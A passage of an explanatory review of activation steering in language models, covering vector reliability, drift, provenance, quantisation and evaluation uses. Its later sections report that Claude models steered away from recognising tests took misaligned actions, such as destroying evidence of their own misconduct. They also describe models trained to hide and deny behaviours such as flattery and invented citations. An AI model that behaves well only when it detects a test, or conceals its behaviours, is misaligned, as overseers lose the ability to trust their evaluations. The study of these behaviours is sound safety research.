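Part of the variation came from the form of the answers. Tan and colleagues balanced their construction data so that the target answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where those were the options. Steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and the favoured one differed between behaviours. Since balanced data doesn't guarantee a balanced effect, an evaluator can check for this bias by splitting the test results by target letter or word.

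Tan and colleagues also added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or to the user's message. Vectors that worked on the original prompts tended to work on the changed ones, but on average less well, especially in Qwen-1.5-14B. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for developers, who usually steer a model because it doesn't already behave as they want.

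### Dependence on the construction examples

Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those built from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. Some of this agreement may arise because large samples drawn from the same 1,000 questions have many questions in common.

The number of examples needed depends on how much the pairs have in common. In the earlier example, each pair's difference had 3 units along a shared direction and 4 along a perpendicular direction of its own. Averaging n pairs keeps the 3 shared units and shrinks the rest to about 4/√n. Two vectors from separate samples of n pairs then have a cosine similarity of about

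9/(9 + 16/n)

The same calculation with only 1 shared unit gives 1/(1 + 16/n).

| Pairs in each sample | Cosine with 3 shared units | Cosine with 1 shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Agreement among the pairs also helps predict whether steering will work. In the data that Braun and colleagues studied, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose pairs had differences pointing in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports this relationship. Researchers can measure the agreement before steering by computing the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference.

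A vector that barely changes between samples may still depend on the format of the examples. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others. Quite different directions can therefore have similar average effects.

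To measure how the choice of examples affects behaviour, Yang and colleagues built each intervention from five different sets of 24 examples per concept, without retuning the strength, and computed the standard deviation of the gain in overall score. On Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR gained 0.63 on average with a standard deviation of 0.12, so it worked with any of the sets. The difference of averages gained only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. It varied little because it had hardly any effect, so the low variation doesn't show that it is reliable. A control built from randomly divided examples had a similar standard deviation of 0.03.

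The scarce-data test in *FaithSteer-BENCH* seems more reassuring, since using 10% of the data changed the refusal score by at most 4%. However, Ding and colleagues averaged three random samples, and an average can stay steady while the individual vectors differ. That spread matters more than the average to a developer, who will deploy one vector from one sample.

### Drift over long conversations

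In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input. Models also usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reuse them when generating later ones. If steering was applied to the earlier tokens, later replies depend on both the steered text and the steered activations in the cache, and the steering vector is then applied again. A small disturbance in the first reply could therefore grow in later ones.

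*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, using five concepts and follow-up questions that depended on the earlier conversation. The steering strength and other settings came from the first turn. The table shows the share of replies that both expressed the concept and were at least somewhat fluent.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
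|---|---|---|
| New method proposed in the paper | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
| CAA | 36% | 10% |

CAA declined because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the new method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that expressed it without being fluent, calculated by subtracting figures in the table, rose from 2% to 18%. Yang and colleagues also found that the intended effect survived and the side effect grew when they changed the language. The test covered only five concepts and one model, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the decline.

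Steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) uses ten-turn conversations to test a steering method that acts on every token. To separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the later requests, it also tests each request alone. From the second turn to the tenth, it reports scores 0.65 lower in conversation than for the same requests alone. A version trained on long contexts kept an overall score of 1.33 to 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 for the original version at turn 10. Training on single replies therefore caused at least part of the decline.

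Repetition in a steered conversation should be compared with repetition in an unsteered one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) counts the sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn and the four-token sequences that have already appeared. Both counts tend to rise as any conversation continues, because there is more earlier text to match. If 30% of the four-token sequences in the tenth reply are repeats with steering and 22% are repeats without it, steering accounts for at most 8 percentage points. Both conversations should have the same opening and the same simulated user, since a user who keeps asking the same thing will get repetitive answers from any model.

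### Small changes to the operating point

The tests so far change the input and keep the intervention fixed. A developer should also make small changes to the intervention's strength, layer and token position on the same inputs. If such a change destroys the effect, the chosen setting may have worked only by chance or because of some detail of the calibration prompts.

Ding and colleagues observed that some methods respond unevenly as the strength increases, with isolated peaks. Suppose two directions give the target answer these average probabilities:

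| Strength | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Direction A is the safer choice because its result hardly depends on the exact strength, although a rule that takes the highest score would choose direction B at strength 1.0. Ding and colleagues preferred settings in a stable region, but only to break near-ties in calibration score. A stricter rule would score each setting by the worst result among its neighbours, which here gives 0.68 for A and 0.49 for B.

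For small steps, drift grows with the square of the strength. Raising the strength by 20% therefore adds about 20% to the intended effect but 44% to the drift, while lowering it by 20% removes 20% of the effect and 36% of the drift. If the behaviour stays nearly constant over a range around the chosen strength, as it does for direction A, the lower end of that range is usually better.

Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one varied little across behaviours. It was layer 13 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B. This supports choosing the layer once per model, but neighbouring layers might still work much less well. Adding the same vector one layer earlier or later tests whether it still works when slightly misplaced. Building a new vector at the neighbouring layer tests whether the concept can also be edited there. The first test can fail where the second succeeds,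 because the layers may represent the concept along different directions.

The token position where a steering vector is added is easy to change by accident. Tan and colleagues added the vector at the last token of the prompt, whereas the method in *DIAL* steers every token. Steering every token means intervening hundreds of times in a long reply, so a strength calibrated for one method does not carry over to the other. The last token of the prompt can also be a question mark in one format and a marker that opens the model's turn in another. A developer can test sensitivity to position by moving the vector by one token, and by starting it at the first token of the reply instead of the last token of the prompt.

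Trying every combination of three strengths, three layers and two token positions takes 18 runs, including the original setting. A researcher can do this on a small set of prompts, as long as she measures both the intended behaviour and drift on the retain set in each run. If a neighbouring setting fails, she can move her chosen setting away from it and repeat the tests on fresh prompts.

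## Provenance of directions, features and model versions

A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers. Nobody can tell by reading them which texts they came from, which model they suit, or whether adding them makes replies more formal or less. Suppose a developer's formality vector passes all her tests, but a colleague then deploys an older file with a similar name, or adds the right vector to a compressed copy of the model. The developer's test results no longer apply, and without a record of what she tested, they may not notice.

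### Source texts and token positions

Researchers often treat the choice of texts used to make a steering vector as a detail of the set-up. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied that choice and kept the steering method fixed. For instance, to get replies full of emoji, a researcher can record activations from a prompt that asks for emoji, from the same prompt followed by an emoji-filled answer, or from the answer alone. In each case, the researcher can use the activations at the last token or average them over all tokens, which gives six possible sources for the vector.

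They built vectors from each source by up to five methods. Mean averages the activations from examples of the behaviour, and Diff-Mean takes the usual difference between the averages for examples and counterexamples. PCA takes the direction along which the example activations vary most, and Diff-PCA does the same with the differences between example and counterexample activations. The last method uses the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active across the examples.

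The tests covered 20 behaviours in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The behaviours were mentioning one of 11 everyday things, adopting one of seven styles, talking nonsense, and refusing every question. A reply counted as a success if a judge model detected the behaviour and the text was still readable. The table gives the average success rate over all models and methods, then the results for Diff-Mean on Gemma-2-9B.

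| Source | Average | Gemma: style | Gemma: everyday things | Gemma: nonsense | Gemma: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, last token | 48% | 93% | 71% | 89% | 54% |
| Prompt, all tokens | 33% | 95% | 61% | 96% | 5% |
| Prompt and answer, last token | 25% | 69% | 85% | 97% | 4% |
| Prompt and answer, all tokens | 43% | 97% | 74% | 96% | 48% |
| Answer, last token | 22% | 79% | 31% | 26% | 63% |
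| Answer, all tokens | 20% | 67% | 19% | 1% | 43% |

Answers alone were the worst source of steering vectors on average, although they visibly contained the behaviour. Ye and colleagues think the useful signal is strongest when the model is about to produce the behaviour, as at the end of the prompt. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving antonyms. Vectors read just before the model answered "big" with "small" steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already included "small".

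The source that ranks best on average isn't always the best in a particular case. On Gemma, the best source for refusal was the last token of the answer, and the same method produced nonsense between 1% and 97% of the time depending on the source. A developer who records only "difference of averages, nonsense examples" leaves out most of what determined her result.

Each figure uses the layers and strength that scored best on the test questions, which inflates it. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions, directions from the last token of the prompt still beat those from the averaged answer by 20 to 29 percentage points. The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. On Llama, a second judge model raised the rate for averaged answers from 12% to 59%, but the rate for the last prompt token rose by nearly as much, so the gap between the two sources remained.

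They also propose a cleaner source of directions, called tail subtraction. The researcher gives the model an instruction, three worked examples, a question and the beginning of an answer, and records the last activation. She then records the last activation for the same question and beginning without the instruction or examples, and subtracts it from the first. The difference should isolate the behaviour better, because both prompts contain the same question and beginning. With averaging, using tail subtraction instead of subtracting ordinary counterexamples raised success from 60% to 86% on Gemma, from 35% to 55% on Llama and from 58% to 73% on Qwen.

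A vector can also work less well on tasks unlike those in its source texts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took 36 vectors from prompts designed to bring out a style and applied them to summarising and writing emails, where the traits were much weaker.

### What a feature's label rests on

An automatic label for a sparse-autoencoder feature is based on the texts that activate the feature, so it may not describe what steering with the feature does.

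Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that a feature's label is usually checked by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength, which is only one of many possible test conditions. They varied the strength, steered with features alone and in groups, and compared the results with those from random directions. Steering with features labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself also produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B. They also found that the model could do without any one of three features, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text.

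Ye and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On Gemma, steering with features that were active at the last token of the prompt succeeded 70% of the time. Steering with features active across finished answers succeeded only 21% of the time, even though Ye and colleagues kept the best one they found for each behaviour. Feature labels are based on texts where the feature is already active, which is closer to the less successful method.

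Nobody has a good general figure for how often labels fail. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that choosing features by their activation patterns can also miss some that have the desired effect. Any failure rate would depend on how strict the test is. Many of the random directions Danilov and colleagues tested also had some consistent effect, so a lenient judge could confirm almost any label.

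A good benchmark score for the whole autoencoder doesn't validate its individual features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions were frozen rather than learned. In one comparison, the frozen versions explained only 27% to 43% of the variance in activations, against 81% for the trained one, but they scored nearly as well on a test of causal editing (0.49, against 0.53 for the trained one).

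Even a correctly labeled feature can have the wrong sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with known true features, where one learned feature pointed in the opposite direction from the true feature it matched. The code always pushed in the positive direction, and because the output could not go below zero, the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The feature appeared to do nothing until the researchers made the sign a required input.

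### Moving to another version of the model

Developers often fine-tune their models or quantise them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits (for example, 8 or 4 rather than 16) to save memory. After such a change, a developer can keep using the old vector or build a new one from the same texts. Most of the evidence on these two options is indirect, because it comes from probes, autoencoders or comparisons of angles.

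*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models and reused the frozen probes after 12 kinds of model update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests after quantisation, but in 43% after fine-tuning with adapters and 54% after fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model. Across all updates, probes for private information degraded most, with drops this large in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present but represented differently.

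AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a shift that makes a fixed threshold less accurate. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) constructed data in which every score shifted by the same amount. AUROC didn't change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Conditional steering also relies on a fixed threshold, so after an update it could act on the wrong prompts even if its scores still rank them correctly.

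*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) ran the same text through a model before and after rounding its weights. An autoencoder feature "survived" if its activations in the two runs had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
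| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than before rounding, yet nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the change in features. The 4-bit figures are less relevant to practice, because Duan used the simplest form of rounding and common 4-bit methods lose less. Features with high peak activations survived much more often. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter in Gemma survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. These results don't show how well the damaged features would steer.

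Autoencoders can also remain usable after other changes to a model. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an official autoencoder for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model. It left 2.4% unexplained after one pruning method set half of the weights to zero, and 7.7% after a cruder method. But an autoencoder's reconstruction quality is separate from whether its features still work. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which retrained models repeatedly on their own output, reconstruction for Gemma clearly deteriorated, while tests of individual features gave mixed results.

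Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered quantised models, using a new vector for each precision. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit vectors, and the 4-bit vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. When they matched the effect on sentiment across three models, steering at 8 bits reduced accuracy in school mathematics about as much as steering at 16 bits did (a difference of 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7). At 4 bits the interval was too wide to tell whether the reduction was similar.

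Quantisation alone did far more damage in one case, cutting Mistral-7B's accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering. A developer who compared a steered 4-bit model with the unsteered 16-bit one would wrongly blame the steering vector for that loss. Bhandari and Wade didn't test the 16-bit models' vectors on the quantised models, so their results don't cover the case where someone compresses a model but keeps using the old steering file.

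### Why a high cosine is not enough

Two vectors built from different examples in the same model also differ a little, and Varshney argues that a cosine between model versions means little without this comparison. If a researcher splits n examples of each kind into halves and builds a vector from each half, the expected cosine is about

1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where d is the number of dimensions and ρ is the distance between the two class averages, divided by the typical spread of activations within a class along one dimension. The formula compares the squared length of the true difference with the squared length of the sampling noise. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with n = 256, ρ = 61.3 and d = 1,536, κ is 627 and the expected cosine is 0.994. Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of an original and a quantised model in 2025, but not how many examples they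 used, so a reader can't tell whether 0.996 is high.

In Varshney's test, the direction from the 8-bit model had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original. The direction from the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.9647 with the original, while directions computed from separate halves of the data in the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.9803 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The first value is three standard deviations below the second, so the direction had probably rotated. The test is cautious because both versions of the model were given the same prompts and share most of the sampling noise.

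A cosine of 0.9647 is an angle of about 15 degrees, which may hardly matter for steering. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, control directions about 26 degrees from the real one had nearly the same effect. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and rudeness from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. However, they scaled each vector to the typical activation length in the model they were steering, and a developer who only copies a vector file would not do this.

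Transfers lost more in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. Base models kept 28% to 38% of the gain with vectors from their instruction-tuned versions, and 32% or 74% with vectors from versions specialised in mathematics.

The angle alone therefore doesn't show whether the old vector works. The developer has to apply it to the version she will deploy and repeat the tests for the intended effect and drift. Varshney collected 45,000 replies in such an experiment with quantised models but withheld the success rates because nobody had yet checked the automatic refusal classifier against human judgement.

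### Shared files

People also share steering vectors online, and a developer who downloads one adds a third-party component to her system. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, found that such components can contain hidden behaviour that ordinary functional checks miss. They audited eight open-source steering libraries and distribution platforms and found no digital signatures or hash verification. Most of the files used formats related to Python's pickle, which can run code on the user's machine when a file is loaded.

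The first defence is to use a file format that stores only numbers and descriptive text, such as safetensors. A vector for one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions should contain 4,096 numbers, and the developer can reject a file that contains anything more. This protects her computer from code in the file, but the numbers can still steer the model badly.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the hash in the test report, it is the file the testers used. A match doesn't show that the file is safe or correctly labelled, since any file has a valid hash. The hash also has to reach the user by a separate route, because someone who can replace a file on a website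 can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

A digital signature solves that last problem by tying the hash to a key that only the publisher holds. The signature shows who vouched for the file, and its value depends on how carefully the publisher tested the file.

Rebuilding the direction tests the label more directly. The developer runs the stated model on the stated texts, computes the vector herself and compares it with the download. Small differences in hardware can change the last decimal places and therefore the hash, so she should compare the cosine and the length rather than the hashes. She should require a cosine very close to 1, because even at 0.99 the part of the download perpendicular to her vector is about 14% of the download's length, and she doesn't know what that part does. Deploying her own copy is safer than deploying the download, but her copy will reproduce any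 fault in the source texts, so she has to read those as well.

### Keeping a record of the tests

Luo and colleagues kept an unusually complete record for *SteerCheck*. They recorded a hash of each direction before looking at its results, so they couldn't quietly swap in a better one later. Before seeing the corresponding outputs, they also fixed the pass thresholds, the number of control directions, access to each part of the data and the stopping rules.

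They also recorded failed and abandoned runs. One entry covers an early study in which both expected effects came out with the wrong sign. Another covers a plan for 199 controls per family, which they dropped because its estimated power was 0.887, below the 0.90 they required. These entries matter because repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass. If a useless vector has a 5% chance of passing a test, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one pass, and a reader who sees only the successful run can't correct for the other nine.

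Luo and colleagues had saved the random seed, so they could later rebuild all 960 control directions and discover the alignment leakage, which they hadn't planned to look for.

Luo and colleagues disclose some things that still went wrong. One type of report did not record the hash of the script that produced it. Someone opened a file, which broke the seal meant to show when it was first read. All three human raters' files carried the same rater number. After correcting this, the researchers showed that undoing the correction reproduced the original hashes exactly, so no rating had changed. A hash is good evidence that a file's contents are unchanged. It is weaker evidence of timing, because a hash that stays on the researchers' own computer doesn't prove when they wrote it, whereas a dated public registry would.

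### A sample record

The table is a filled-in record for an invented formality vector and an invented model.

| Field | Entry | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed effect and sign | Adding it makes English replies more formal. Formal replies: 41% without steering, 79% when added, 18% when subtracted | The label is wrong, or someone reversed the subtraction |
| Source texts | 300 customer questions, each with an instruction to answer formally and one to answer casually; hash 5d20… | The pairs also differ in topic, or someone has edited them since |
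| Position read | Last token of the prompt | A colleague rebuilds the vector from finished replies and gets a weaker one |
| Construction | Formal average minus casual average; script version 1.4 | A different method, or a bug in one version of the script |
| Sampling check | Cosine of 0.98 between vectors from two halves of the pairs | Too few examples to determine the direction |
| Model | Example-8B-Instruct, release 2; weights hash e81b… | Someone has fine-tuned or updated the model |
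| Precision | 4 bits, for building and testing | The tests used a 16-bit model that no customer will meet |
| Prompt format | Chat template 3 | The last token is now a different token |
| Operating point | Output of layer 16, counting from 0; every token of the reply; strength 0.8 | The software counts layers from 1, so the vector goes in one layer too early |
| Scale | Vector length 5, typical activation length 50, so the addition is 8% of the activation | Someone has rescaled the vector to length 1, and strength 0.8 is now a fifth of the tested dose |
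| File | 4,096 numbers, safetensors format; SHA-256 hash 9af3…; signed by the testing team | A damaged, replaced or confused file |
| Independent rebuild | Cosine 0.9999, same length to within 0.1% | The file didn't come from the stated texts |
| Pass criteria | Fixed on 3 March, before testing: formality up by at least 25 points, fewer than 1% of retain answers worse | Someone loosened a threshold after seeing the results |
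| Result | Formality up by 38 points; 3 of 1,200 retain answers worse | The summary claims more than the test found |
| All runs | One crashed, two failed at layer 12, one passed at layer 16 on fresh prompts | The pass was the best of many attempts on the same prompts |
| Repeat the tests if | The weights, precision, prompt format or file changes | Old results stand in for tests of a new system |

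## Steering and ablation in developers' and auditors' model evaluations

Most of the experiments so far used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which anyone can download and edit. A company that sells access to a larger model can run the same interventions on it before release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such experiments since 2024. Auditors have also tried using steering to find hidden behaviours in a model and to test whether a concept such as gender influences its decisions.

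### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics from the millions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model. They steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on two knowledge tests, MMLU and PubMedQA. For all 29 features, accuracy was largely unaffected between −5 and 5 but fell sharply at more extreme strengths.

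Even within this range, steering changed answers on subjects that the feature's label did not mention:

| Feature | Effect on the labelled subject | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

A feature specifically about immigration changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, so the labels were a poor guide to which feature would have the larger effect. The knowledge tests could not have revealed these effects. Some side effects were beneficial. For example, a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

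Anthropic estimated each result from only ten sampled answers per question, so the smaller changes may be noise. In a limited comparison, prompting had intended and unintended effects similar to those of steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), other researchers found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. Refusals did not explain the lower scores, because the model never refused a benchmark question.

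### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic later used steering to check how reliable its own safety tests were. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, and researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the result does not reliably predict how it will behave in use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report on a model released in 2025, describes an experiment on this problem. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four of these had become more active on safety tests during training. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

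They steered the model away from these vectors at every token position and then counted misaligned actions, such as destroying evidence of the model's own misconduct.

| Test | Unsteered replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
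| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the first test, steering away from any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but it led to misaligned actions for only some of them. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It notes that the steered model still misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

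An earlier training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering. On the first test, some vectors raised its rate of misaligned actions above Claude Sonnet 4's. Because the final version was less affected, Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations, in which a second model played the user and looked for bad behaviour. Steering with several of the vectors increased the bad behaviour that the second model flagged. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

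### What the controls rule out

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random autoencoder features of the same length. On the first test, none of them produced a misaligned action, and they reduced mentions of tests less than the original steering did. The misconduct therefore probably depends on the direction of the steering, not just its size.

Ten controls are few, though, compared with the 320 per family that Luo and colleagues used. Even a vector that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Several of Anthropic's vectors led to misaligned actions, which strengthens the case, but the vectors overlap in meaning, so they are not independent tests.

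The controls also matched the length of only the ten features, while the four vectors built from pairs of prompts kept their different lengths. Luo and colleagues found that even directions of equal length can disturb the output by different amounts.

Anthropic tuned the steering strength "ad hoc" to make the effects as large as possible without seriously degrading the text, and excluded replies that a classifier marked as garbled. The 8–9% figure is therefore the highest result from 14 vectors at a strength chosen to produce large effects, and isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

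Excluding garbled text doesn't rule out milder damage from steering. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. An unsteered model that misbehaves usually does reason about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action or weakened its reasoning.

Alternatively, the vectors may represent ethics as well as evaluation awareness. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. A feature for suspicious content, for example, might help the model recognise fraud as well as tests. Suppressing it could then cause misconduct even in a situation the model took to be real.

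To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers sampled 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot. Among replies that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. The steering experiment found what Joshi and colleagues call control handles, but there is only weak evidence that the model relies on the same features without steering.

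### Later system cards

Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness again in Claude Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) for that model covers a wider set of tests under this heading, including deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Testing knowledge is useful because it can reveal a loss of ability that tests of behavior would miss.

The passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger thezvi, reports that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on the other evaluations. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may assist with misuse more readily in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case this check would also protect against misuse in real use.

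thezvi thinks it should not be difficult to test the second explanation. One way would be to measure how active these representations are during real attempts at misuse, but only the developer has both the conversations and the activations. The review also reports that steering reduced what the model said about being tested but, in at least some cases, did little to its unspoken awareness. If so, the small effects on behaviour may partly reflect incomplete suppression.

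Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. The finding about representations comes from reading activations, so it has the same limits as findings from probes.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

Anthropic's researchers knew which concept they wanted to suppress, but an auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering and other tools help such an auditor.

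They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. They then trained both models in each pair not to admit the behaviour, one more strongly than the other.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. In most conditions, the agent had one tool besides chat. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct.

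The steering tool gave the agent a normal reply and a steered reply to the same question. One version used an honesty vector, built from an honest and a deceptive response. The other used a confession vector, built by comparing replies that began as confessions with replies that began normally. Sheshadri and colleagues computed each vector separately for each model and added it to every token position at layer 40. They chose the strengths by trying nine values on 12 of the models. Higher strengths revealed more about the hidden behaviour but made the replies less coherent.

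| Tools available to the agent | Correct identification |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and many varied reply openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many varied text completions | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a helper model to write the inputs and did not need the target's activations.

Honesty steering made the agent worse because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. An auditor should therefore treat a confession under steering as a hypothesis and check it on the unsteered model.

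The confession vector worked better and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. While tuning the steering tool, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried persona vectors, the trait directions that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, but these did worse than both other kinds of vector.

The value of looking inside the model also depended on how it had been trained. The table gives the average change in success, compared with chat alone, for the five tools that used activations (the two steering tools and three that only read activations).

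| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

The four changes average almost zero, in large part because of honesty steering. The other four tools average about 3 points better than chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results include models they had used to tune the tools, which should have favoured the tools slightly. A more capable investigator might make better use of the tools, since the agent sometimes guessed wrong even when it had relevant evidence. Behaviours planted through narrow training may leave clearer internal traces than those that emerge during ordinary training, so real hidden behaviours could be harder to find.

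### Shifting gender and race inside a model

An auditor who already has a concern, such as gender bias in lending, can test for it more directly. The usual method is to change "male" to "female" in an application and compare the model's answers. But other details in the application may also suggest a gender, and they may affect the model's answer even if the explicit word doesn't.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the concept inside the model instead. They leave the stated gender out of the application and edit its activation h as follows:

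h' = h − ((h − h₀)·d)d + λv

Here v is the gender vector, d is v scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average activation on neutral texts. The subtraction moves every application's activation to the same neutral point along the gender direction. Adding λv then moves it towards masculine (λ = −1) or feminine (λ = 1).

Suppose d = (1, 0), v = (3, 0) and h₀ = (2, 1). An application at (5, 4) moves to (2, 4) when λ is 0, stays at (5, 4) when λ is 1 and moves to (−1, 4) when λ is −1. The auditor records the model's prediction at 11 values of λ and fits a straight line. If the line falls by 5 percentage points per unit of λ, the bias score is −5. Gender counts as irrelevant to the decision only if the score is close to zero, within a limit the auditor sets.

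Cyberey and colleagues tried this on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in four simulated tasks: criminal verdicts, credit scoring, college admissions and medical exam questions. Both methods showed little bias in the admissions and medical tasks, so steering doesn't reveal bias in every task. The methods often disagreed on credit scoring. A negative score in the table means the model was less likely to rate women as bad credit risks.

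| Model | Steering, two different vectors | Stated gender | Names given only to one sex | Names over 90% one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11, −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36, −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17, −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
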